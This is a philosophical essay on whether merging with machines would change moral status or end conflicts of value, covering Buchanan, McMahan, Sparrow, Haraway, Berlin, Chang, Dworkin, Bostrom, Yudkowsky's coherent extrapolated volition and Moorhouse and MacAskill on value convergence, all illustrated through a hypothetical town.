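In a hypothetical case, a dam fails above a town that has only one boat. The boat can reach either the pumping station, where an engineer with advanced implants is stranded, or a farmhouse with five people who declined implants, but it can't reach both in time. The engineer reasons ten times as well as any of the five and can expect to live another 400 years, while each of them can expect another 40. Nobody else's safety depends on any of these six people.

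On Buchanan's and Wilson's views, all six are persons and count equally, so the engineer's brilliance gives her no extra claim. Most people who agree would send the boat to the farmhouse because more people are there. A few philosophers would draw lots instead, so that the engineer has some chance of rescue.

McMahan's figures concern killing one person to save others, and the rules for rescue may be different. If similar ratios applied, a supra-person would count for between 1.1 and 2 ordinary people, so the boat should still go to the farmhouse. The engineer might not be a supra-person, since reasoning ten times as well may be only a greater degree of an ability ordinary people already have.

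Agar expects a much wider gap. He thinks it would be a mistake to rescue a cat from a burning building instead of a person, and most people would say the same about five cats. If the engineer stood as far above the farmers as a person stands above a cat, the rescuers should save her and leave five farmers to drown. The result would be the same if status rose steadily with ability, because she would count ten times as much as each farmer. That view would also rank the farmers among themselves, and McMahan says he knows of nobody who holds it.

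Alternatively, all six could have equal status, and the rescuers could try to prevent the greatest loss. The engineer would lose 400 years, and the farmers would lose 200 between them.

| View | What the engineer counts for, if each farmer counts for 1 | Where the boat goes |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, which all six pass | 1 | The farmhouse |
| A second threshold with a narrow gap | 1.1 to 2 | The farmhouse |
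| A second threshold with a wide gap | More than five | The pumping station |
| A sliding scale of ability | 10 | The pumping station |
| Equal status, with years of life added up | 10 | The pumping station |

The last row is the hardest for defenders of equality. Even if they establish that everyone has equal moral status, merged people could still be rescued first because they would have more to lose. To prevent this, defenders of equality also need to argue that each person has an equal claim to rescue, however long their life would be. Many people already accept something like this. Few would let five pensioners drown to save one healthy child, even if the child had more years ahead of her than all five combined.

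Merger could also weaken the engineer's claim to rescue. If a machine in the hills held a copy of her mind from that morning, and she could live on through it, she would lose only one day, and the boat should go to the farmhouse on almost any view. *Weak transhumanism* (2023) mentions a 2020 argument by J. Gray that radical enhancement might lower a being's moral status. One reason to think so is that a being that is very hard to harm needs less protection. Kurzweil and Schneider disagree about whether the copy would be her, and the rescuers would have to answer that question before they chose a direction.

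### Thomas on machines built under capitalism

Philosophers who argue about whether posthumans would rank above humans usually say little about who would make posthumans, or why. In *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, Alexander Thomas (2024) considers this a serious mistake. He complains that transhumanists discuss enhancement as though it would arrive in a society without an economy. He would rather look at how existing technologies have spread and who has used them to control whom. Machines already do much of the work of the financial system, so he thinks people and machines have been merging for some time.

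Thomas argues that the word "enhancement" already implies a ranking, because nothing can be better without a scale to measure it on. Transhumanists favour things that are easy to measure, such as years of life and intelligence, which they can score with IQ tests. He regards these tests as a dubious method with a compromised history. He finds that transhumanists write less about well-being, which is harder to measure. Many of them avoid the problem of ranking by leaving every decision to the individual, but this also makes the individual responsible for whatever goes wrong, including the consequences of refusing enhancement.

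The book centres on an immanent critique, in which Thomas judges transhumanism by values its own supporters profess. Max More and Natasha Vita-More say that transhumanism needs inclusivity, plurality and constant questioning of what we know. Thomas thinks all three would fail if technology kept developing under present-day capitalism. He argues that "data totalitarianism" would undermine the questioning, "transcendent conformity" the plurality, and "systemic dehumanization" the inclusivity.

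Conformity could come about in the town even if each resident were free to choose from fifty kinds of implant. If every large employer used the same software to rank job applicants, most people would pick the implant it scored highest. The other forty-nine would still be allowed, but the company that wrote the scoring rules would in effect have decided what counted as a better mind. Cheaper implants wouldn't change this, because employers would still rank applicants by the same rules.

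Thomas ties his criticism to current economic conditions, so social democrats such as Hughes could agree with most of it and conclude that the conditions need to change. Thomas is less hopeful, because he thinks transhumanism and capitalism both treat everything, including people, as a means to some further end. Even a public health service would treat people this way if it ranked patients by how productive an implant would make them.

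### Sparrow's race between generations

In *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow points out that buying a technology first can also be a handicap, although most forecasts of inequality put the first buyers ahead. He notes that writers on enhancement tend to assume, often without saying so, that the technology will keep improving. If it improves quickly, each group of enhanced people will lose out to the next in the competition for jobs and other important goods. He calls this an "enhanced rat race" and warns that people might be obsolete by their early twenties.

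Suppose that each year's babies receive an enhancement 10 per cent more powerful than the previous year's, and that nobody can upgrade later. Someone born n years after another person will be 1.1ⁿ times as capable. A woman who starts work at 22 will eventually compete with people born five years after her, who are 1.6 times as capable. By 45 she will face 25-year-olds who are 6.7 times as capable. Her experience will help, but perhaps not enough. Sparrow concludes that it may be rational to prefer a world without many of these enhancements, if the competitive disadvantages they create outweigh the direct benefits.

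This argument is strongest for genetic changes, which people receive once, before birth. An implant's software can improve overnight, but better electrodes require surgery, and a person who has already had three operations may reasonably refuse a fourth. People whose minds run entirely on computers could in principle upgrade as often as they liked, though after enough upgrades they might have little in common with the people they used to be.

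The race Sparrow describes wouldn't create a fixed ruling class, which may make it sound fairer than a caste system. Everyone would be among the most capable for a few years and then fall behind. But the older generations would still own most of the land and hold most of the offices, and they would have a strong reason to write laws that protected them from their children. As a result, the most capable generation might not be the most powerful.

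Many people expect brain implants to increase inequality. In 2016 the Pew Research Center asked 4,726 American adults about implants that would improve the concentration and thinking of healthy people, and 73 per cent expected inequality to increase because only the wealthy would be able to get them at first. In November 2021 Pew surveyed 10,260 American adults, and 56 per cent said that widespread use of such implants would be bad for society, while 13 per cent said it would be good. Both surveys took place before Neuralink's first human implant in 2024, and people's expectations are poor evidence of what a future technology will do. But the results suggest that voters would be suspicious of the first merged people, as Hughes predicted.

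### Haraway, Hayles and Braidotti on the human

Fukuyama wants to protect a shared human essence, but critical posthumanists think the idea of such an essence has caused much harm. Rosi Braidotti opens *The Posthuman* (2013) by observing that not everyone can say with certainty that they have always counted as human, since the supposedly universal human was in practice a white, able-bodied man. She rejects both a return to that ideal and an economy that treats all living things as material for profit.

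On this view, a merged society would repeat an old mistake if it made the enhanced mind its new standard of a full person. Bostrom would agree that posthumans shouldn't exclude anyone. His remedy is to grant full moral status to more beings, whereas Braidotti asks who set the conditions for granting it. Her question is worth putting to the town council, though it helps the people in the boat less than Buchanan's threshold does.

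N. Katherine Hayles traces a related error in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). She describes how researchers in cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication in animals and machines, came to think of information as separate from the material that carries it. This made it natural to suppose that a mind could move from a brain to a computer and remain the same mind. Hayles objects to the fantasy that people could escape their bodies and their limits by joining themselves to machines, but not to the joining itself. The town's shared mind may think of itself as pure thought, but it needs a warehouse, electricity and a great deal of cold water, so it has to bargain with farmers.

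Donna Haraway's essay "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985) is the oldest of these works and the most relevant to conflict. A cyborg is part organism and part machine. Haraway knew that the figure came out of military research and capitalist industry, but she thought it could be turned against them. Many stories about human beings begin with a lost unity and promise its return, such as the Christian story of Eden and some Marxist accounts of a time before people were alienated from their work. The cyborg was assembled from parts, so it has no original unity to return to and no reason to expect that everything will one day fit together.

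Haraway's main targets included other feminists whose theories claimed to speak for all women, because in practice those theories left out women whose race or class had given them different lives. Each person belongs to several groups whose claims on her can conflict, and Haraway denied that any one of them is her true identity. She wanted people to form alliances around what they chose to do together, without first having to become the same. The schoolteacher in the town could side with other implanted residents against the company, with the farmers over the reservoir, and with her daughter's shared mind on another issue.

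For Haraway, joining people to machines gives them more connections without making them whole. She thought a cyborg world could be a final system of control over the planet. It could also be one in which people no longer feared permanently partial identities and contradictory viewpoints. Neither possibility ends in harmony, and she urged readers to keep both in view.

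## The view that no merger can make all values compatible

Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969) opens by arguing that if everyone agreed about the ends of life, only questions of means would remain, and "experts or machines" could settle those. Berlin, an Oxford philosopher and historian of ideas, first gave the text as a lecture in 1958, and he was thinking of revolutions, not of people merging with machines. He thought people would never reach such agreement, however clever or well-meaning they became, because some things worth wanting exclude others. If he was right, people who merged with machines would still have to give up some goods to get others, and they could still disagree about which to give up.

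### Berlin's case against a perfect whole

Thirty years later, Berlin explained how he came to this view in *On the Pursuit of the Ideal*, an address that The New York Review of Books published in 1988. As a student, he found that the great philosophers mostly shared three assumptions: that every real question has one true answer, that there is a reliable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together. Value monism applies these assumptions to ethics.

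Machiavelli made Isaiah Berlin doubt the assumption that all true values are compatible. A state like ancient Rome needed proud and forceful citizens, and Machiavelli saw that Christian humility would never produce them. Without condemning humility, he pointed out that nobody could have both moralities and left his readers to choose. Berlin came to see similar conflicts in ordinary life. Strict justice leaves no room for mercy, a spontaneous person can't also plan everything, and complete freedom for the strong would destroy the weak.

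Berlin calls the idea of a perfect society incoherent, not just out of reach. If justice and mercy always agreed in some better world, he argues, the words would mean something else there. A mercy that never departed from strict justice would not be what we call mercy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* points out that he also appealed to ordinary experience, in which people keep having to choose between ultimate ends. Experience is evidence only about the kinds of being we have met, whereas a truth about concepts would hold for any mind.

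Berlin also blamed the belief in a final harmony for mass killing. If a perfect society is possible, almost any sacrifice seems justified to reach it, and anyone who resists must be ignorant or wicked. Berlin attributed this reasoning to Lenin, Trotsky and Mao, who he said put no limit on how many people could die for such a society. Following the Russian writer Alexander Herzen, he added that the deaths are certain but the promised society never arrives.

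The link between monism and cruelty is psychological, since a monist could consistently hold that nothing good requires killing the innocent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin observed that pluralism can excuse injustice too, as when politicians say that taxing the rich to pay for poor people's medical care would sacrifice liberty. Even so, Berlin's warning applies to anyone who expects merging to end conflict permanently. A town council that expected this would find it hard to respect the three thousand residents who declined to merge.

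### Why pluralism is not relativism

Some of Berlin's readers, including his friend the historian Arnaldo Momigliano, took views like this for relativism. Berlin replied in his address that relativists treat values as tastes, with no more to discuss than when one person likes coffee and another likes champagne. A pluralist thinks that many different ends are really worth pursuing, and that people can understand ends they don't share. A farmer beside the reservoir can see why someone might want to think as one with a thousand others, even if she would hate it herself, and she can also criticise it. Berlin thought most societies throughout history had shared some values, and he allowed no compromise over evils such as slavery or torture for pleasure.

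According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Isaiah Berlin's contrast between values and tastes is less clear than he thought, because someone who takes her coffee white can understand someone who takes it black. The entry also gives two possible readings of his claim that values are objective. He may have meant only that people do in fact hold certain values, or he may have meant that human nature makes certain things good for human beings. The second reading gives him firmer ground for condemning slavery, but it also makes values depend on human nature, which merging with machines might change.

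### From pluralism to merger

Berlin never wrote about merging with machines, but his pluralism supports an argument about it.

1. Greater intelligence and knowledge can end conflicts that come from ignorance.
2. Greater wealth can end conflicts that come from scarcity.
3. Some conflicts come from neither, because having one good in full means going without another.
4. Merging could make people more intelligent, better informed and richer, but it would not make those goods compatible.
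5. Some conflicts of value would therefore remain after people merged.

The first two steps concede a great deal. They would dispose of the town's quarrel about whether a software update ruins people's sleep, and of its quarrel about water. A little arithmetic shows how the third step differs from the second. Suppose the reservoir supplies R units of water, of which the warehouse uses a and the farms use b. Then

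a + b ≤ R,

and a bigger reservoir lets both of them have more. Now let c be the share of a woman's thoughts that her daughter can read, and p the share that her daughter can't. Then

c + p = 1.

R doesn't appear in the second equation, so no amount of wealth can raise both c and p.

### Complete understanding and privacy of mind

The schoolteacher wants both closeness to her daughter and thoughts of her own. Suppose a new link lets each of them follow the other's every thought. It is free and never fails, and after a week's trial the teacher knows exactly what it is like. Even without scarcity or ignorance, she can't have both complete mutual understanding and a private mind, because a private mind has thoughts that nobody else can follow.

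A mother whose mind was completely linked to her daughter's would also lose the chance to confide in her. When a mother talks about an old failure, she shows trust, because she could have kept quiet. She couldn't show trust this way if her daughter already knew everything through the link.

Opening the link only some of the time would give the teacher much of both privacy and understanding, but not all of both. If she opened it only on Sundays, the understanding would be incomplete, and her daughter would know that she saved some thoughts for the other six days. Most people would probably settle for something like this. An uploaded teacher with a very long life would have more time for each, and could spend fifty years with the link open and fifty with it closed. But after the open years her daughter would remember what she had read, and deleting those memories would restore the mother's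 privacy only by destroying the understanding.

Her choice need not be a sad one, and plenty of people might gladly give up all their privacy for closeness like this. They would still lose their privacy, though, and a more intelligent teacher could not give them both.

### Promises and the power to edit desires

Merged people might also be able to change what they want. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom calls a being with complete power over its own internal states "autopotent". Such a being could easily drop an addiction, but it would have trouble making promises.

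Suppose a man promises to look after his wife through a long illness, and after three hard years he wants to leave. Today he would have to live with that wish, and his wife could take some comfort in knowing that his love and conscience would not vanish overnight. If he could edit his own mind, he could delete the wish to leave, but he could just as easily delete the wish to stay and any guilt. His promise would last only as long as he chose to keep the motives behind it, so his wife would have less reason to rely on it.

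He could instead lock the desire by telling the device to refuse any change to his loyalty for twenty years. That promise would be firmer than any a human has made, but he would have given up the power to edit himself where he was most likely to want it. Odysseus made a similar choice when he had his sailors tie him to the mast, because he couldn't be safe from steering towards the Sirens while he was still free to do so.

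People already face a milder version of this conflict. A law that makes divorce easier gives couples more freedom but makes marriage less binding. Editing would extend the same choice to the desires themselves. No single promise could be both locked and open to revision, though a defender could fairly say that people would gain an option, since nobody today can lock a desire, and that they could decide which promises deserved a lock. The conflict fits Berlin's view that every solution creates a new situation with its own unpredictable needs and problems.

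### Two lives and a small improvement

Two goods can exclude each other even when one is plainly better. Choosing the better one still means losing the other, but the choice isn't difficult. Pluralists need a further idea, incommensurability, to explain why well-informed people might go on disagreeing. Berlin used the word to mean that values have no common unit of measurement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses it in a stricter sense, for two things that are not equally good even though neither is better.

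The philosopher Joseph Raz made a well-known argument for this by comparing two successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. The same reasoning applies to a nineteen-year-old in the town who must choose between life in the shared mind (A) and life on her family's farm (B).

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, the same life in the shared mind with slightly better health, is better than A.
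3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, so A+ would be better than B.
5. A and B are therefore not equally good.

The third premise seems plausible. If the two lives were exactly equal, the smallest advantage would settle the choice, but slightly better health would hardly settle it for someone who was really torn between them.

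A more intelligent mind could help if the girl's trouble were ignorance. Chang (2017) argues in *Hard Choices* that ignorance isn't always what makes a choice hard. Someone might taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and find neither tastier. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but it still doesn't taste better to her than the sorbet. She is the authority on what tastes better to her, so she isn't missing any information. Chang thinks people can also be confident enough of such judgments in weightier matters, just as they can be confident that they turned off the kitchen lights without going back to look. This step is less secure, because the girl has never lived either life, and a mind that could simulate both might discover that one was better.

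Some philosophers reject the conclusion. In *The Case for Comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020) argue that of any two good things, one must be at least as good as the other, and that many ordinary inferences would fail without this principle. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) answer one set of their arguments and defend incomparability. John Broome thinks that in such cases it is merely vague which option is better, just as it can be vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Chang grants that the small-improvement argument alone doesn't rule out this kind of vagueness.

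The dispute affects how much enhanced minds could settle. If Dorr and colleagues are right, the girl's choice has an answer that a better mind might find. On Broome's view, there may be nothing more to find, although merged people could agree on where to draw the line.

### Chang's fourth relation

Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but denies that it makes the two lives incomparable. Most people assume that if two things can be compared, the first must be better than, worse than or equal to the second. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) proposes a fourth relation, being "on a par". *Hard Choices* explains this relation through two features of the difference between a pair of options.

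| How A relates to B | Does the difference favour one of them? | Is the difference greater than zero? |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | Yes, A | Yes |
| A is worse | Yes, B | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | No | Yes |

The sorbet and the pie differ a good deal in how they taste, but the difference doesn't favour either.

Chang argues that such things are comparable by asking whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems to have been, and they weren't exactly equal. She then imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a thoroughly bad one, each slightly less creative than the one before. Mozart was clearly more creative than the last sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks that one small step along the line can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the line,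 including Michelangelo. The argument resembles the puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand, in which many harmless-looking steps lead to a false conclusion. Chang argues that her case is different, but not everyone agrees.

Parity matters because Chang thinks people can choose rationally between things that are on a par, but not between things that are incomparable. Comparing options on a par doesn't settle which to take, but she suggests that a person can commit herself to one and thereby give herself a reason she didn't have before. If that is right, no other mind, however intelligent, could work out the girl's choice for her. Two equally enhanced people could also face the same options, know the same facts and choose differently without either making a mistake.

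They wouldn't need to quarrel about it as long as each could live as she chose. Conflict arises when everyone has to live under one rule, such as the law on whether sixteen-year-olds may join the shared mind.

### Dworkin's case for harmony

The most developed reply to Berlin is Dworkin's *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011). Dworkin argues that values, properly understood, support one another.

He argues that we have to interpret each value by asking what makes it worth caring about, so we can't first discover what liberty is and then check whether it conflicts with equality. He understands liberty as the freedom to do as one likes with what is rightfully one's own while respecting other people's rights. If liberty meant freedom to do anything one likes, a law against murder would reduce it, yet a man who is stopped from killing his critics loses nothing of value. A fair tax doesn't reduce liberty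 as he understands it, so on this account liberty and equality no longer conflict.

Dworkin treats personal values the same way. Suppose a colleague asks what you think of his bad manuscript, and it seems you can't be both honest and kind. Dworkin would have you think harder about what kindness is, since it may not be kind to let a man publish a bad book. In the schoolteacher's case, his followers could similarly argue that closeness, properly understood, includes respect for privacy, because good mothers and daughters don't want to read each other's every thought. On this view, the complete link would offer her a distorted form of closeness, and she would lose nothing by refusing it.

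Dworkin adds that the statement "these values conflict" is itself a moral claim and needs its own defence. Someone who can't see how to reconcile two values may say that she is uncertain, but not yet that they can't be reconciled. This is a serious point against pluralists, who often treat centuries of disagreement as proof that no right answer exists. It also makes merger look more promising, because better minds might finish interpretations that humans have left incomplete.

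Berlin anticipated part of this argument when he insisted that "liberty is liberty, not equality or fairness or justice". A person who gives up some freedom for the sake of justice may be right to do so, but she has less freedom afterwards. The murderer is an easy case for Dworkin. A harder case is a healthy traveller whom officials hold for two weeks because she may be carrying an infection. The rule may be perfectly fair, but she has lost something that mattered, and many people would think she deserved compensation. Dworkin could accept that she has borne a burden and deny that anyone wronged her. The two sides would then agree about most of what happened to her and disagree mainly about whether to call it a loss of liberty.

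Dworkin also accepted that nobody can fit every good into one life, but he denied that this is a moral conflict, in which a person does wrong whatever she chooses. So even on his view, the girl who joins the shared mind misses what the farm would have given her. And even if all values were compatible, people could still be in conflict. The farmers and the shared mind could both believe in the unity of value and still offer rival accounts of it for centuries, unless their values converged for some other reason.

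### Must a very good future be perfect?

Optimists about technology can accept all of Berlin's premises and remain optimists, because those premises don't establish how good an imperfect future could be, even if they rule out a perfect one.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* imagines a "solved world", where machines can do every practical task better than people. Bostrom worries less about conflict than about purpose, since it is unclear what people would do all day. His answer draws on pleasure, rich experience, activities that people enjoy for their own sake, goals they set themselves, and ties to other people and traditions. This answer does not require all goods to be compatible.

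The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays in 2008 and 2009 about what he calls fun theory, the study of what would make a future worth living in. He thinks nobody would want to live in many imagined utopias, because their creators removed the hardships but forgot to include challenge, surprise and people who matter to each other. He also thinks human values are many and can't be reduced to happiness, which makes him a pluralist of a sort, though a much more hopeful one than Berlin.

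Berlin would have had little reason to object. In his 1988 address, he warned against dramatising the incompatibility of values and said that people can soften conflicts through compromise. If merging cured most diseases and ended poverty, the teacher's difficulty over privacy would be minor by comparison.

His warning about cruelty still applies, because a future doesn't have to be perfect for people to think it worth killing for. Someone who expected it to be a thousand times better than the present might think it justified a few million deaths. Yudkowsky recognised this danger and argued in 2008 that people should keep to their rules against harming others even when breaking them seems to serve a good end, because they are too good at inventing excuses for harm.

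Berlin cared about the freedom to choose, and he thought people value it so highly because their ends conflict. In a fully solved world, where no ends ever conflicted, that freedom would lose its central importance. In Bostrom's world, some goods still exclude others, so people would have real choices to make, and this imperfection might be one of its attractions.

### Would pluralism hold for posthumans?

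Berlin said that human ends are many but not infinitely many, because they must lie within "the human horizon". His example is a man who worships trees. We can understand the man if he thinks the trees are sacred to a goddess, but if he worships them only because they are made of wood, Berlin no longer knows what he means. His ends then lie beyond the horizon, and Berlin doesn't count them among the plural values that human beings can recognise in one another.

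Merged minds might one day have ends as strange to us as that. Berlin couldn't rule this out, because he did not believe in a fixed human essence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares his view of human nature to our ability to recognise a human face. Faces vary enormously and no formula defines them, yet we can tell which are human. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Isaiah Berlin*, he also thought only a few of our basic concepts depend on how minds have to work, and that people can change many of the others.

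The pluralist claim has two parts. The first, that complete openness excludes privacy, is true of any mind because it follows from what the words mean. The second, that openness and privacy are both good, may be true only of beings like us. A posthuman that had never wanted a private thought would lose nothing by living without one. It might face other conflicts, but we have no experience of such minds and can't say which. A mind with a single ultimate aim, such as proving theorems, would have no conflicts between ultimate ends, although it could still lack the time or electricity to do everything that aim required.

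Berlin's pluralism therefore applies less clearly as minds become less like ours. It applies fully to the town, where most residents still want both company and solitude. It also applies to anyone deciding whether to become posthuman, because she is still human when she decides and has human goods to lose. If she chose to stop caring about privacy, she would end the conflict by giving up one of the values, which Berlin would not count as reconciling them.

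Relations between posthumans and everyone else might be harder than pluralism suggests, because Berlin's hopes for compromise rested on people's ability to understand one another. If the shared mind came to want something the farmers found as baffling as the worship of wood, the two sides could still divide the water, but the farmers would be bargaining with a neighbour whose aims they couldn't imagine holding.

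The shared mind would also trouble Berlin because it combines individuals into something larger. Spisiak (2023), in *Isaiah Berlin's Liberal Humanism*, argues that Berlin made the individual person the basic unit of politics and distrusted attempts to split persons into parts or combine them. He had seen regimes sacrifice real people to imaginary ones, such as the nation. A fully merged hivemind might be a real agent, in which case part of his objection would no longer apply, but he could still ask whether anyone inside it was suffering.

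### What pluralists ask of politics

Pluralists agree that no political system can secure every good, but they draw different conclusions. Suppose the shared mind opens a school for its members' children. The school teaches that closeness is the best thing in life and that wanting privacy is an illness. The pupils seem happy, but most of the farmers are appalled.

Under Berlin's approach, which he admitted was a little dull, the council would put avoiding extreme suffering first. It would then balance the remaining claims case by case, without a formula, and expect to revise the result.

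John Gray's *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000) argues that liberals have pursued two aims, rational agreement on the best way of life and peace between many ways of life. He thinks pluralism undermines the first aim but not the second. On this view, liberal freedoms are some goods among others, with no general priority, and a society can be legitimate without being liberal as long as it avoids the worst evils. Gray would want the town to seek a modus vivendi. The school might stay open if the shared mind left the farmers' water alone, although the pupils would then bear the burden of a peace between adults. Such a bargain might also fail if one side became much stronger than the other.

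In *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), William Galston gives groups wide freedom to live by their own values, provided that their members can leave. He requires more than the bare legal right to exit in Nozick's framework. Members must know about the alternatives, be able to assess them, be free from brainwashing, and be able to take part in another way of life. A school that taught children to see privacy as an illness would probably fail at least one of these conditions.

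George Crowder goes further in *Liberalism and Value Pluralism* (2002), arguing that people who face many incommensurable goods need to be able to judge between them for themselves, so a liberal state should promote personal autonomy. He would want the pupils to learn about other ways of living and to practise criticising their own. Gray can object that autonomy is only one more good, and that a pluralist has no grounds for putting it first. This objection is serious. Crowder himself argued in 1994 that pluralism gives no support to liberalism, though he later changed his mind, and Berlin told an interviewer that he believed in both but saw no logical connection between them.

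Judith Shklar's essay "The Liberalism of Fear" (1989) avoids the problem because it doesn't base its politics on pluralism. Shklar starts from cruelty and the fear it produces, which she considers the worst evil, and asks for limits on anyone strong enough to inflict it. She would ask what happens to a pupil who refuses a lesson, and whether his parents dare to complain. She would put similar questions to the company that runs the implants, since a firm that could cause pain from a distance would have a power that few police forces have ever had. People who agree on little else can agree on the need for such limits. The weakness of this approach is that a device might remove the fear and leave the power in place, so that a pupil whose implant kept him calm would have nothing to report.

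Stuart Hampshire, in *Justice Is Conflict* (2000), held that conflict is the normal condition of cities and souls. He expected people to keep disagreeing about what is good, but thought they could accept a fair procedure, whose oldest rule is to hear the other side. He would ask for a tribunal at which the teachers, the farmers and some former pupils could all speak. Because he applied the rule to individual minds as well, he might also ask whether the shared mind listens to its own doubts. A fair hearing can still end in a bad decision, and Hampshire accepted that the losing side might continue to think the decision was wrong.

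Chantal Mouffe distrusts political consensus because she thinks it always leaves somebody out and often conceals who holds power. She would be alarmed if the council handed the school question to an AI model of child welfare and declared the matter closed. Spisiak finds a similar fear in Berlin, who thought technocrats turn political questions into technical ones by assuming that everyone already shares their aims. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), Mouffe distinguishes an enemy, whom one wants to destroy, from an adversary, whose ideas one fights while accepting their right to defend them. She would want the farmers and the shared mind to contest the question in public, under rules that let this year's losers try again at the next election.

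## Would enhanced minds come to share the same values?

Two people can accept that closeness and privacy exclude each other and still agree about how much of each to give up. If Berlin was right, merged people would lose some goods whatever they chose, but they might all make the same choice. Whether they would depends largely on what happens to people's aims when they know more, reason better and can alter their own minds.

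### The case for agreement

People often argue about right and wrong when they really disagree about facts. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect the law to have different effects. In the town by the reservoir, many residents who don't want sixteen-year-olds to join the shared mind may believe that nobody can leave it unharmed. If fifty members left with their memories and mental abilities intact, some of the opposition would probably fade.

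Other disputes continue because someone has made a mistake that she would admit if she saw it. A farmer who belongs to a cooperative that pools its members' property might condemn the shared mind for doing the same. AI advisers could cheaply point out such mistakes to everyone, as often as needed. Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that philosophy has moved slowly because human brains are bad at it, and that even the best philosophers can barely do it. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that each person could one day run billions of simulations of their own reflection, each covering millions of years.

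Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, have a further reason to expect agreement. If slavery is wrong in the way that seven is prime, careful inquirers should reach that conclusion from different starting points, as mathematicians do. There is some encouragement for this view in recent history. Attitudes to slavery, women and democracy have changed in the same direction in many countries, and most undemocratic governments now claim to be democratic, which would have seemed strange two centuries ago.

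### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a way to give a very powerful AI a goal without letting its programmers choose humanity's values. The AI would work out what people would want under better conditions and act where their wishes agreed. The proposal therefore relies on some agreement among those wishes.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B. To extrapolate someone's volition is to predict what he would want if he knew more, thought faster, were more like the person he wishes he were, and had grown up further together with other people. The wish to be a better person can outweigh a strong desire. If Fred has decided to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies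 killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody, the AI would leave the murder out of his volition.

The AI would then look for coherence, which means strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes. This is more than counting heads, since a weak, confused preference among 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10 per cent. Yudkowsky names three things that make a wish a poorer guide:

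- Spread is unpredictability, as when a person's future wish depends on chance.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a man would reject a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't.
- Distance is the difficulty of explaining the wish to the person as he is now.

Where people diverge, the AI would mostly leave options open and wait for them to decide. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves will probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That would be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with them. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down or call a programmer instead of guessing, so that the attempt would "fail visibly and safely".

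Yudkowsky revised these rules within days. He decided that the rules about degrees of agreement probably belonged to a later stage, designed according to people's extrapolated wishes, because a requirement to compromise might be impossible to remove once in place.

The procedure needs less agreement than its name suggests. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, gives the example that nearly everyone might want an AI not to turn them into paperclips. Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely" that there was a single unifying moral theory for everyone to find. In the town, his AI might block an update that would kill thousands of people but leave the residents to decide whether sixteen-year-olds may join the shared mind.

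Partial agreement could also be worse for some people than none. Yudkowsky considered a world in which the extrapolated wishes of 80 per cent of humanity form one coherent group and those of the other 20 per cent another. The larger group might vote to disenfranchise the smaller, or to make sure its members grew up selfish too. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to write a list of rights into the AI, because the programmers would then be imposing their own values. He suggested instead that a "Last Judge" might approve or reject the predicted outcome but not change it.

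### What people agree on now

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it. They think this is unlikely. They accept that advanced AI would settle many factual disputes, but doubt that today's agreement about values would last.

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these goods are useful for almost any purpose, so people can want them for different ultimate reasons. Hedonists think a life goes well if it contains a lot of pleasure and little pain, while preference theorists think it goes well if the person gets what she wants. Both would want to cure a farmer's arthritis, the hedonist because it hurts and the preference theorist because it stops her from doing the orchard work she wants to do.

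Hedonists and preference theorists agreed about the farmer's arthritis when neither could do much more than treat it, but as technology improves, they recommend increasingly different lives. Given enough power over her mind, a hedonist might replace her days with unbroken bliss, leaving her hardly any wishes about orchards or anything else. A preference theorist would think she had lost nearly everything she cared about, and might instead give her an orchard of 10,000 varieties, a hundred years to tend it, and as many cold mornings and failed grafts as she wanted, though the hedonist would consider many of those mornings wasted.

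People also agree partly because they would suffer for disagreeing. The Mormon Church once endorsed polygamy, but the US government pressured it heavily to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Residents of the town might likewise express common values because they need each other's water, roads and business. If merging made some of them self-sufficient, they would have less reason to conform.

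Moral progress is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that liberal values may have spread because of historical luck, because they helped industrial economies, or because trade and the fear of war rewarded conformity. These causes may not continue once machines do the work. Values also may not be converging. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) cites a study by Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev that found a growing gap in values between Western countries and much of the world over 40 years. Acceptance of divorce and homosexuality, for example, rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed level or fell in Africa and Asia. MacAskill adds that he and Moorhouse have not vetted the study, and that its result depends on which values one measures.

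### Two walkers

People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who set out from the same spot. After ten metres they are bound to be close together, but after a hundred miles they may not be.

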